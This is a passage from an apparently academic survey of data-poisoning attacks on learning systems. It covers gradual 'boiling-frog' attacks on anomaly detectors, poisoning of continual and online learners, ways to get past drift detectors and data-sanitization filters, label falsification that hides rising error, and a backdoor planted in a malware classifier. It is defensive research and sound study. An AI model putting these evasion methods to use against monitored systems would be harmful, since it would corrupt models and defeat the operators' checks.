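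Many detectors limit their memory by dropping one stored request for each new one. Dropping a random request has the same effect, on average, as the fixed weight of 1/n. Dropping the oldest makes the attack faster, because the first requests dropped are honest ones near the starting point. By the same arithmetic, a shift of 2r would then take about 1,160 planted requests instead of 2,000.

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored request most similar to the new one, which should preserve variety. In simulations, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of planted points. When the data had many features, the shift grew faster than with the fixed weight.

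### How honest data limits the shift

So far, the attacker has supplied all the new data. If honest requests keep arriving around the original mean, they pull it back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share v of the data and has already moved the mean by D · r. With a weight of 1/n, each planted request moves the mean another r/n away, while an honest one moves it back by D · r/n on average. The shift stops growing when the two effects balance:

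v · r = (1 − v) · D · r, so D = v/(1 − v)

An attacker who supplies 5% of the data can therefore move the mean by only about 0.05r, however long the attack lasts. With n = 1,000, 95% of that shift occurs within about 3,150 requests, about 160 of them from the attacker. An attacker with 20% of the data could move the mean by 0.25r, and moving it by 2r would require two thirds of the data. These figures are averages, and the mean fluctuates around them, though less when n is large.

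Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web traffic at a German research institute and collected malicious requests from 20 known exploits. The attack was dangerous mainly because the mean had to move so little. The malicious requests lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the accepted range, so the formula predicts that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide them.

Simulated attacks for the hardest and easiest exploits closely matched these predictions. For the exploit predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic, the attack failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. For the one predicted to need 5.5%, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

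Sending 5.5% of a popular website's traffic would be expensive and easy to notice, but on a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, 60 planted ones would be enough. The attacker's share can also change during the day. If the attacker sends 50 requests an hour and honest traffic falls from 950 an hour to 150 at night, the share rises from 5% to 25%, and the limit on the shift rises from 0.05r to 0.33r. A detector that averages over several days of traffic would smooth out this rise, but one that uses only the last hour would not.

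### When the limit fails

The formula v/(1 − v) assumes that the detector accepts every honest request. As the mean moves, however, some honest requests on the far side fall outside the accepted range. The detector flags these requests and stops learning from them, although they would have pulled the mean back most strongly.

A simple example with one feature shows how much this can matter. Suppose honest values lie evenly between −r and r, with a mean of 0. Once the attacker has moved the detector's mean by D · r, the detector rejects a share D/2 of the honest values. The ones it still accepts have an average of D · r/2, so they pull the mean back only half as far as before. The balance becomes

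v = (1 − v) · (1 − D/2) · D/2

An attacker who controls 5% of the data can now move the mean by up to 0.11r, about twice the earlier limit. Above 20%, there is no limit, because the honest data can't balance the planted data once v/(1 − v) exceeds ¼, the largest possible value of (1 − D/2) · D/2. The mean then keeps moving until the detector rejects all honest values, after which no honest data pulls it back.

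Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor false alarms, meaning honest requests that the detector flags. In the example, the attacker with a 5% share causes false alarms on 5.6% of honest requests, which an operator who checks the alarms would probably notice. If the operator stops the updates and restores a safe version whenever false alarms exceed a share α, the average shift, in multiples of r, can't exceed

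(v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v at 5% and α at 0.5%, the limit is 0.058, only slightly above the original 0.053. On the recorded web traffic, an α of 0.5% was high enough not to interrupt normal operation. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, perhaps for 24 hours, so that the operator can estimate the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it.

The proof assumes that legitimate traffic stays the same apart from random variation. If legitimate traffic changes, false alarms rise even without an attack. An operator who responds by stopping updates then prevents the detector from adapting when adaptation is most important. An attacker might provoke this deliberately.

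### Boiling-frog attacks on more complex detectors

Security researchers call gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of a detector that monitors traffic across a whole computer network. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. It treats variation in those directions as normal and large variation in any other direction as suspicious.

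An attacker can exploit a detector's retraining by sending extra, irregular traffic along the route that a later attack will use. When the operator retrains the detector, it learns that traffic on this route often varies. In a boiling-frog attack, the attacker adds slightly more traffic before each retraining. If the extra traffic started at 1% of the normal volume and grew by a tenth each week, it would pass 10% after 25 weeks, though no single week would add more than one percentage point.

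PCA is easy to poison because it measures variation by squaring each deviation, which gives large deviations a lot of influence. Suppose 100 measurements each deviate from the average by 1 unit, and an attacker raises five of those deviations to 10. The average squared deviation rises from 1 to almost 6, but the median deviation stays at 1. Rubinstein and colleagues countered the attack with a version of PCA that uses a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't dominate. This version helps most against occasional large bursts. An attacker who could add traffic to more than half of the measurements would shift the median too.

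Industrial plants often use a different kind of detector, an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It reconstructs familiar patterns accurately, so a large gap between the real and reconstructed readings sets off an alarm. Operators retrain it regularly, but only on readings that caused no alarm.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, concluded that autoencoders resist gradual poisoning well. Their attacker controls a sensor and wants to send false readings without setting off an alarm, for example to report a low water level while a tank overflows. The attacker knows everything about the detector, an autoencoder, and feeds it readings that shift gradually from normal values towards the false ones. They tried this with ten attacks recorded at a test water-treatment plant in Singapore and could hide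 only four, all in much weaker forms. For three of the four, adding two related sensors to the detector stopped the poisoning. The detector had missed the weakened fourth attack even without poisoning, and when the alarm threshold was lowered, the poisoning failed there too.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by the same researchers and two others, largely reversed this conclusion. They retested seven of the ten attacks against detectors that processed 2 to 30 readings at a time. The simpler of their two poisoning methods succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector, usually with fewer than 20 poisoned recordings. Two of the attacks succeeded against detectors that used the same four sensors that had stopped them in 2020.

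The size of the attacks probably explains much of the difference. In the 2020 tests, the false readings were often far outside anything the detector had seen, such as 1.8 when normal readings ran from 0 to 1. In 2022, the researchers simulated the attacks again and changed the readings by no more than the width of the normal range. Both papers found that false values are easier to hide if they would be normal at another time, such as a reading of half-empty when the tank is full. The later paper is therefore better evidence about moderate attacks, while the earlier one suggests that extreme readings remain hard to hide.

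Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, because recorded data doesn't change in response to an attack as a real plant does. In a plant, a false reading makes the control system open or close valves, which changes the readings from other sensors. The attacker had to predict how the plant would respond to each poisoned reading, since a bad guess could set off an alarm or shut the plant down too early. All four attacks tested eventually caused a shutdown, after 4 to 11 rounds of poisoning. The detector raised no alarm in three of them, and in the fourth it raised one only just before the shutdown.

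These results still depend on an unusually well-informed attacker. In 70 tests on artificial signals, poison designed for an autoencoder never hid the attack from a different type of network, although it did reduce the size of the error that the network detected. Lowering the alarm threshold, looking at longer sequences of readings, and running two detectors with different sequence lengths all made poisoning harder. In one test, the attacker needed 8 poisoned samples to fool the first detector and 5 to fool the second, but 62 to fool both at once.

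### Whether early or late poison has more effect

Like the simple detector, many other models update after every example. The usual rule is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for the model's parameters, g is the gradient of the loss on the latest example, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The two ways of updating a mean are special cases. Keeping the whole history means using a learning rate of 1/(n + i), which shrinks as data arrives, and limited memory means keeping it at 1/n.

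The learning rate η determines which examples matter most. If a model learns a mean with η fixed at 0.1, the latest example has a weight of 10% and one from 50 updates earlier has only 0.05%, so a late attack is the most effective. If η instead falls quickly, for example as 0.5/t after t updates, the early examples have the most weight, with the first keeping about eleven times as much as the hundredth.

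In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) found the same pattern in linear classifiers that learn from a stream of examples. They used four datasets, including spam and handwritten digits, and let the attacker alter a limited number of examples anywhere in the stream. When the attacker cared only about the final classifier, the best places to attack were near the end of the stream if the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, and near the beginning if it fell quickly.

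Causing errors throughout the stream was harder, because a single burst of poison mainly affects the classifiers that come soon after it. The best approach was usually to spread the poison out, often with a concentrated dose at the start to teach the wrong rule and regular smaller doses to reinforce it. Attacks that accounted for the order of the data did more damage than ones that ignored it or only flipped labels, except on an artificial dataset with only two features, where the new attacks were less effective.

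Among Wang and Chaudhuri's classifiers, those whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable. Large early updates could override their clean initial training, and the small later updates could do little to repair the damage. A long memory protects a model only if the data that influences it most is clean. A detector with a complete history is hard to move because it starts with n clean examples, each of which counts as much as any later one.

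Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the classifiers from the second half of the updates, so that no small set of examples has too much influence, but didn't test this. Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance, including the honest examples. A real attacker would have to guess future ones, and would probably do less damage.

### Poisoning one task in a sequence

When a neural network learns tasks one at a time, each new task tends to overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An attacker can make this forgetting worse by poisoning a single task, which is the case K = 1 in the theory of continual learning described earlier.

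In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can see the data for only one task and can't see the network. A company that supplies the images for that task would be one example. The researchers blurred the images for either every class in the task or half of the classes, and left the labels correct.

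The table shows the network's accuracy on clean test images after it had learned all the tasks. The researchers split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third. With Tiny ImageNet, they poisoned the fourth of six tasks, which had 20 classes. They trained the network using Learning without Forgetting, which stores no old images and trains the network to keep its previous answers as far as possible.

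| Dataset | Blurred classes in the poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 59.1% | 39.9% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | One of two | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None | 23.0% | 47.3% | 65.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | All 20 | 12.5% | 23.3% | 58.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 of 20 | 17.5% | 33.9% | 62.0% |

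On CIFAR-10, blurring only one of a task's two classes did far more damage to the other tasks than blurring both. The network could tell the two classes apart by the blur, so it had less need to learn what the objects looked like. On clean test images, it almost never chose the blurred class and chose the other one too often. The damage persisted through two more tasks with clean data, and the network learned those tasks less well too. On Tiny ImageNet, however, blurring every class was worse for all the tasks.

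When the researchers trained a network on all the CIFAR-10 classes at once, blurring the same images cut accuracy on the two blurred classes to 0.1%, but accuracy on the other classes rose slightly. The network sees clean images of the other classes throughout this training, and they counteract the poisoning just as requests from honest users pull back a detector's mean. In task-by-task learning, nothing counteracts it while the network trains on the poisoned task.

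This also explains why the attacker needs so much of one task's data. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Pawlak and colleagues blurred all the images in half of one task's classes, or 5% of the training set. The attack was much weaker when they blurred only 80% of the images in those classes. The attack needs almost complete control over the classes it targets, so it is a much larger intervention than a boiling-frog attack, even though it happens only once.

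Protecting the network's old answers more strongly did not solve the problem. On CIFAR-100, raising the strength of this protection tenfold reduced the damage to later tasks from 12.6 to 7.4 percentage points but increased the damage to earlier tasks from 3.1 to 7.1 points. Another method penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, but its results are hard to interpret because it reached only 18.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without poison.

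Storing some old images worked better. With a memory of 2,000 examples, the attack still ruined performance on the poisoned task but had almost no effect on the others. The researchers point out that, by design, every stored image from earlier tasks was clean. An attacker who poisoned several tasks could get poisoned images into the memory, and the network would then train on them repeatedly.

As with the poisoned X-ray labels, the network's owner can't rely on ordinary accuracy checks, because the images set aside for checking usually contain the same blur. Pawlak and colleagues instead propose saving a copy of the network before each task and measuring how much training changes its internal responses to the task's images. Poisoned tasks tend to change these responses more than clean tasks do across the network's layers. The owner sets a threshold using an early task known to be clean. If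 the change from a later task exceeds that threshold, the owner restores the saved copy and skips the task.

With a simple threshold, this method caught 80% of the attacks that blurred every class and 60% of those that blurred half of them. It also wrongly flagged about 2% of clean tasks. At that rate, if only one task in 100 were poisoned, the owner would discard about two clean tasks for every poisoned task in the stream, and would still miss some of the poisoned ones.

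## Why gradual drift is hard to detect

A check that catches one badly poisoned task can miss an attacker who spreads the same change over many updates. Each step is small compared with ordinary week-to-week variation. The model's owner often compares new results with recent ones, which the attacker has already shifted. Overall averages hide damage to small groups. The correct labels needed to measure errors arrive late or come from the attacker.

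### Small steps need a lot of data

Suppose a spam filter normally misclassifies 5% of messages, and its provider checks a sample of messages each week to see whether that rate has risen. The measured rate varies from sample to sample even if the filter stays the same, so the provider needs a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be chance. Statisticians often choose a 5% significance level, at which the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and 80% power, at which it detects a real change of a given size 80% of the time. The number of labelled messages needed in each of the two periods is then about

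n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard normal values for the chosen significance level and power.

Detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200 labelled messages per period. An attacker who raises the rate by 0.2 percentage points a week reaches 7% in ten weeks, but detecting the first step, from 5.0% to 5.2%, takes about 190,000 labelled messages in each week. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so a step one tenth the size needs almost 90 times as many messages. With 2,200 messages a week, the test would give an alarm at the first step about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if the error rate had not changed.

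### Comparing with last week or with a fixed reference

A provider that compares each week with the one before sees the same small difference each time, so its chance of noticing the drift never improves. If it instead compares each new week with results from before the attack, the difference grows. With 2,200 messages a week, this comparison has about a 31% chance of triggering an alarm in the fifth week and an 80% chance in the tenth.

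A fixed reference can cause false alarms when legitimate data changes. If a new kind of legitimate mail raises the error rate to 7% and keeps it there, the provider gets an alarm in about 80% of weeks until it replaces the reference, whereas a comparison with last week would probably give one alarm at most. A golden dataset can also go out of date. But each time the provider judges a change harmless and updates its reference, it risks accepting an attacker's shift as normal.

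Some changes go undetected no matter how much data the detector has. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies these changes for detectors that compare a window of current data with a reference window and update after every data point.

| Reference data | Changes the detector always misses |
|---|---|
| The window just before the current one | Any pattern that repeats exactly once per window length |
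| A fixed window from the start | Any later pattern that repeats once per window length and has the same average as the reference |
| All data so far | Changes within the initial reference period, if the data then stays constant at that period's average |

The table does not include a steady rise. With unlimited data, even a comparison with last week would reveal one, so gradual poisoning is hard to detect because samples are limited. In tests on artificial streams of 1,000 points, the detectors behaved as the theory predicted in 24 of 25 combinations of stream and reference.

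Hinder and colleagues also used these blind spots to look for leaks in a drinking-water network. They monitored changes in pressure, which also follows people's daily and weekly habits. A detector with one-day windows flagged weekends, but one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak. An attacker could exploit one-week windows by poisoning data only on Sundays. Once that pattern was established, the detector would find no difference between weeks. Running several detectors with different windows leaves fewer patterns that all of them miss.

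### Changes that averages hide

If the attack raises the error rate from 5% to 7% for a group of messages that makes up only 2% of the provider's traffic, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.04%. Detecting that change in the overall rate would take about 4.7 million labelled messages per period. Testing the group separately takes 2,200 labelled messages from that group, which means labelling about 110,000 messages in total if the provider samples at random.

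In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) tested four common drift detectors on artificial loan applications in which the correct decisions gradually changed for one randomly chosen group. In one example, the model's accuracy fell to zero for a group that made up 2% of applicants, while overall accuracy fell by only about 2%. The detectors were almost perfect when the group made up about 10% of the data or more, but unreliable for smaller groups, where they missed changes rather than giving more false alarms. The researchers had tuned each detector on the same kind of data, and nobody was trying to hide the change, so a real attack on a small group would probably be harder to detect.

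The obvious remedy is to monitor groups separately. Giobergia and de Alfaro (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, describe a system that finds every combination of attributes that is common enough in the training data, such as women under 36 who work in the private sector. It then compares the model's performance on each group with a fixed reference window:

t = |μ_ref − μ_now| / √(ν_ref + ν_now)

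The two μ values are the estimated performance in the reference and current windows, and the ν values measure the uncertainty of those estimates. Dividing by the uncertainty keeps a few unusual cases in a small group from triggering an alarm.

Monitoring more groups produces more false alarms. With 100 groups tested at the 5% level, about five would give a false alarm in each period. The provider could divide the 5% among the groups and test each at the 0.05% level, but it would then need about 5,300 labelled messages per group instead of 2,200. For a group that makes up 2% of traffic, that means labelling about 260,000 messages overall. The system also ignores groups below its minimum size, and an attacker may choose one of those.

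### Late labels and labels from the attacker

All these figures count labelled cases, which are usually a small part of the total. A provider that labels one message in 100 needs 11 million messages to get 110,000 labels. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid. Even a four-week delay would let the attacker in the spam example add 0.8 points to the error rate before the first results came in.

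Labels from users are quicker to collect but easier to falsify. At a true error rate of 7%, the filter makes 154 mistakes on 2,200 messages, compared with 110 at 5%. An attacker who labels 44 of the misclassified messages to match the filter's wrong answers brings the measured rate back to 5%. The attacker can therefore hide the whole increase by controlling 2% of the labels, provided they belong to messages the filter gets wrong.

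The provider could instead monitor the messages, which requires no labels. This method can't detect label flipping, because flipping doesn't change the messages. Many harmless changes in what people write would also set off alarms.

### How common drift detectors work

Drift detectors are programs that monitor a data stream for signs that a model is out of date. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes more than a dozen. Most of them track the model's errors or compare older data with newer data.

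The Drift Detection Method (DDM), one of the oldest, keeps a running error rate p and its standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of cases so far. It remembers the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and usually gives an alarm when

p + s ≥ p_min + 3 · s_min

Suppose a model has misclassified 5% of 10,000 cases. If its error rate jumps to 7%, the Drift Detection Method (DDM) raises an alarm after about 3,000 more cases, ignoring random variation. If the rate instead climbs evenly to 7% over the next 100,000 cases, the alarm comes after about 54,000, when the true rate is 6.1%. DDM reacts slowly because its running average includes all the earlier, better results.

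Other detectors try to shorten this delay:

- The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) measures the number of cases between errors, which falls from 20 on average at a 5% error rate to about 14 at 7%. It responds better to slow changes than DDM but is less sensitive to sudden ones.
- ADWIN keeps a window of recent results that grows while they are stable. If the averages of an older and a newer part differ by more than a threshold, it signals drift.
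- The Page-Hinkley test adds up how far recent results differ from the long-run average and gives an alarm when the total has moved far enough from its lowest point. Small differences in the same direction therefore add up.

Many systems start storing recent examples when a drift detector gives a first warning, then replace the model with one trained on those examples if the detector confirms the drift. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can exploit this by injecting data that looks like a new trend, so that the system replaces a good model with one trained on heavily poisoned data. An attacker can also inject contradictory data during a real change, so that the model adapts too slowly, or use up a limited labelling budget with examples that look new and informative.

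### Tests under deliberate poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk tested five detectors, including EDDM, on 12 data streams of one million to almost ten million examples. In one set of tests they flipped the labels of 5% to 25% of the examples at random. In the other they injected between 10 and 100 blocks of 250 artificial examples, each imitating a coherent new trend. Every test used the same type of classifier, which learned from the stream and adapted when the detector signaled drift.

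As more labels were flipped, the classifier's accuracy often fell close to that of random guessing. The blocks did even more damage, although 100 of them contained only 25,000 examples, about 2.5% of a million-example stream. Random errors partly cancel out, but a consistent false trend looks like the real drift that a detector is designed to find.

The researchers' own detector did best on all 12 streams. It is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and limits the influence of examples that don't fit. The detector's ranking is more reliable than the size of its lead, because the formula for the paper's robustness score measures loss, but the researchers interpret higher scores as better. They also didn't design any poison specifically to fool the new detector, though a determined attacker would try to.

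More recent tests also show that an alarm gives little information about its cause. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) ran EDDM, DDM and ADWIN on classifiers trained on network traffic from internet-connected devices. EDDM gave the most alarms, and the table shows how many it gave for three of the classifiers at different shares of flipped labels.

| Classifier | No labels flipped | 40% flipped | All flipped |
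|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13 | 3 | 10 |

Poisoning raised the number of alarms for one classifier and lowered it for another. The Hoeffding tree's accuracy was 94.2% with either none or 40% of the labels flipped, so a detector that tracks errors had no change to detect. Nwokoye and colleagues also report that no alarm in the label-flipping tests coincided with a poisoned example, but this is weak evidence. When every training label is false, any alarm during training should coincide with a poisoned example, so the alarms and the poisoned examples probably came from different parts of the data.

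Drift detectors sometimes make poisoning attacks harder. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied systems that send the most unusual files to human analysts and retrain on them. The attacker planted a backdoor using harmless, correctly labelled programs. The attack succeeded only if malware with the trigger fooled the classifier and looked ordinary enough to avoid the analysts. The backdoor worked against the classifier alone at least 87% of the time for every amount of poison in the main comparison, but adding more poison could make the attack less successful against the classifier and detector together.

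These detectors use an autoencoder, which has to tell the poisoned files apart to reconstruct them. There isn't enough room for them all near the centre of the harmless class, so the autoencoder places files with the trigger further out, where they look unusual. This protection is accidental, and the system's design also helps the attacker, since the poisoned files enter the training set because the detector rates them as unusual.

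### The Boiling Frog Threshold study

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (March 2026) measured how fast a gradual change has to be before a detector flags it. The experiments used four simulated robots, each with a world model that predicted its next sensor readings. After 300 normal steps, Hong added a growing error to each robot's velocity readings for up to 700 more steps. Three types of detector checked for unusual prediction errors.

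The drift was synthetic sensor corruption, not an attack, and it didn't poison any training data. The detectors compared new errors with a clean baseline from the first 300 steps. The world models and this baseline stayed fixed, which makes the problem easier than detecting poison in a model that keeps learning.

All the detectors missed slow drift. The share of runs in which they detected drift rose sharply, from almost none to almost all, around a threshold rate that depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For the simulated cheetah, this threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step. Larger world models made more accurate predictions but didn't lower the threshold, because the detectors measured errors relative to each model's normal variation.

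One robot, a one-legged hopper, often fell over before any detector responded. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average and no detector gave an alarm. The hopper was already unstable, and fell in about half the runs even with almost no drift. Making the detector more sensitive isn't a simple solution, because it can cause false alarms. CUSUM, a classical method that adds up small deviations much as the Page-Hinkley test does, gave false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift, because the world model's errors varied too much on their own.

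Hong also found that no detector noticed an error that swung evenly between positive and negative, but the detectors may have missed it because it was small. At a setting of 0.01, the oscillating error never exceeded 0.01 units, while the steady drift reached 7 units after 700 steps. At the highest setting, the oscillation reached only 0.5 units. The experiment therefore doesn't support Hong's claim that such drift is "fundamentally invisible". Hong attributes the result to positive and negative errors cancelling out, but the detectors used squared prediction errors, which can't cancel.

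### Telling an attack from concept drift

Detecting a change doesn't show whether someone caused it deliberately. Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that real drift becomes steadily more common in a stream, while attacks are more likely to come in bursts and make up a small part of the data. But a patient attacker can avoid bursts, and real changes can also be small.

A better clue may be whether the change responds to the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that most drift detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model, but an attacker's changes depend on it. The paper covers changes in the inputs to a finished model, but a spammer who skews a filter through retraining also has to adapt to the filter. A tax office sends refund notices regardless of the filter's threshold. If a new kind of message keeps changing soon after each update and stays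 just below the threshold, an attacker is a more likely explanation. This test would miss a spammer who plants the same examples every week however the filter responds.

For some attacks, no one can settle the question from the data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* proves a version of this for models that learn one task after another. It describes attacks using K, the number of poisoned tasks, and M, the limit on the squared change to each task's data. An attack is frequent if K grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, T, and unbounded if M grows at least as fast as T. It is shifted if the changes have a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero.

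| Frequency | Size | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the model recovers |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Error shrinks to zero with a task-to-task check |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Error shrinks to zero, faster with a specially designed penalty |

Gradual poisoning usually belongs in the first row, since the attacker makes small changes in the same direction again and again.

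The impossibility result covers only regularization-based methods, which fit each new task while penalising changes to the previous parameters. The proof uses a model with one parameter, w, that tries to learn a true value from one noisy measurement y per task. The attacker adds η to the measurement, and the model updates as

w_t = c_t · w_(t−1) + (1 − c_t) · (y_t + η_t)

The defender chooses c_t, between 0 and 1, to set how much of the old value to keep. If the attacker adds the same amount Δ every time, the average error after T tasks is

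Δ + c₁c₂…c_T · (e₀ − Δ)

where e₀ is the error at the start. If the product of the c values shrinks to zero, the model forgets its initial error but ends up wrong by Δ. If the product doesn't shrink to zero, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attack. The paper describes the poison as "statistically indistinguishable from legitimate task shifts".

In the proof for non-shifted attacks, the attacker adds zero-mean random noise. Averaging over T tasks can reduce the squared error from this noise to no lower than M/T, so if M grows as fast as T, the error never disappears.

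These proofs don't rule out every defence. They assume the attacker can poison every task, but an attack on one task in ten also counts as frequent. A defender could limit the damage from that smaller attack, however large the changes, by storing a separate estimate for each task and taking the median. A trusted source of clean data would also help, because the defender could then measure Δ directly.

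### A check that works when attacks are few

If an attacker poisons only a few tasks, the defender can look for unusually large updates. But a large update might mean that the latest task is poisoned, or that an honest task is correcting damage from an earlier attack. The task-to-task check in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* solves this by combining two consecutive updates so that the model's earlier state cancels out. With one parameter and a constant c, the calculation reduces to

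(w_t − w_(t−1)) − c · (w_(t−1) − w_(t−2)) = (1 − c) · (y_t − y_(t−1))

The right-hand side depends only on the data from the last two tasks. Suppose the true value is 10, c is 0.8, and an old attack has left the model at 20. Two tasks with clean data move it to 18 and then to 16.4. The first update, −2, might look suspicious, but the score after the second task is −1.6 − 0.8 × (−2) = 0. If the attacker then adds 20 to the next measurement, the score rises to 4.

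The check flags a score that is several times the recent average. It can't identify which of the two tasks caused the jump, so it discards both and restores the model to its state before them. For linear regression with poisoned labels and the same true parameters in every task, the remaining error is provably at most proportional to K²/T. So if K stays fixed, the error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

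They also tested the check on image classifiers, dividing CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoning ten at random. The check caught all ten attacks on both datasets. On CIFAR-100, accuracy without the check looked fairly stable despite the attacks, so an engineer watching accuracy alone could have missed them. With the check, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model, even though the model could also lose an honest neighbouring task each time the check isolated an attack.

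Storing old examples helped against these occasional attacks, as it did in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments. But under frequent non-shifted attacks on CIFAR-100, the method that stored examples did worse than methods that penalised changes to the parameters. A penalty designed to protect the parameters most sensitive to poison did best.

The task-to-task check has the same weakness as comparing each week with the last. In the one-parameter example, adding 20 to a measurement all at once produces a score of 4. If the attacker instead adds 0.1 more with each task, each score is only 0.02, but after 200 tasks the measurements are also off by 20.

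## Filtering training data and limiting its influence

Model owners who can't tell an attack from an ordinary change can still reduce the harm from bad data. They can remove suspicious examples before training, or train the model so that a few examples can't change it much, whatever they contain.

### How data filters pick out suspicious examples

The simplest data filter removes examples that lie too far from the average of their class. In the spam classifier from earlier, legitimate mail scores 2 on average and spam scores 8, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each class. If its owner discards any message labelled "legitimate" whose score is more than 4.5 points from 2, the filter removes only about 3 of 1,000 genuine messages, but it also removes the extreme message that scored 548 and the 100 planted messages that scored 8. An attacker who knows the rule can instead plant 100 messages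 that score just under 6.5. These move the threshold from 5 to 5.20, not much less than the 5.27 the attacker would achieve without the filter.

Distance is a worse guide when messages have many features. If 5,000 features each vary by about one unit, an ordinary message lies about 71 units from its class average (the square root of 5,000), so the data filter has to allow at least that much. An attacker can use the whole distance in the one direction that moves the boundary. A projection filter therefore measures only how far an example lies from its class average along the line between the two averages:

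score = |(x − μ_y) · (μ_spam − μ_legitimate)|

Here x is the list of features and μ_y is the average for the example's label.

Instead of using class averages, a data filter can compare each example with its neighbours and remove it if, say, most of the ten nearest have a different label. This works well against scattered false labels, because a mislabelled message usually sits among correctly labelled ones. Another filter trains a model on all the data and removes the examples the model fits worst, which are those with the highest loss.

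### What a filter can guarantee

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated an upper bound on the damage any attack could do to a linear support vector machine whose training data passes through a distance filter and a projection filter. The bound has the same form as the limit L_clean + ε · ℓ_max given earlier, and the filters reduce it by lowering ℓ_max, the highest loss on any example an attacker can still plant.

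The researchers first gave the filters the true class averages. Even with 30 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, the upper bound on the error was 7% for the digits 1 and 7, and 10% for photos of dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried raised the error above 4%. Film reviews from the website IMDB were much easier to attack, and three poisoned reviews per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the review was favourable, which gave the attacker many ways to construct poisoned reviews that the filters would accept. The bounds are approximate because they assume that the filters don't discard clean examples that matter.

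In practice, the owner has to calculate the averages from data that may already contain poison. If an attacker plants 400 messages that score 8, the average for mail labelled legitimate rises to 3.71, and the 4.5-point rule now allows scores up to 8.21. The filter keeps all 400 planted messages and discards about 32 genuine ones with unusually low scores. Steinhardt and colleagues found the same weakness. When they took the averages from poisoned data, 30 poisoned images per 100 clean ones raised the digit classifier's error to 40%, though the classifier was still safe with five or fewer per 100.

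### Poison that looks normal

A year later, the same three researchers designed attacks that could get past five kinds of filter at once, including ones based on distance, projection and loss. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. Older attacks, designed without regard to filters, all failed against the same defences.

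Planted points can make each other look normal. One of the five filters removes any point whose fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away. This catches a lone outlier, but in a group of six near-copies, each has five others close by. A filter that compares a point's label with its neighbours' labels has the same problem, because the copies share a label. Against filters that measure distance from a class average, the attack searches for the most harmful points only within the permitted range, since a few planted points barely move the average. The loss filter fails because it uses a model trained on the poisoned data, and that model may fit the planted points well.

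Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularisation could make the damage worse, because it made the model less able to fit the few planted points. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that regularisation helped, but their defender used trusted data to choose how strong to make it. Both studies assumed very well-informed attackers. Koh and colleagues' attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the defence. Some of the planted examples in their study might also have looked odd to a human reader.

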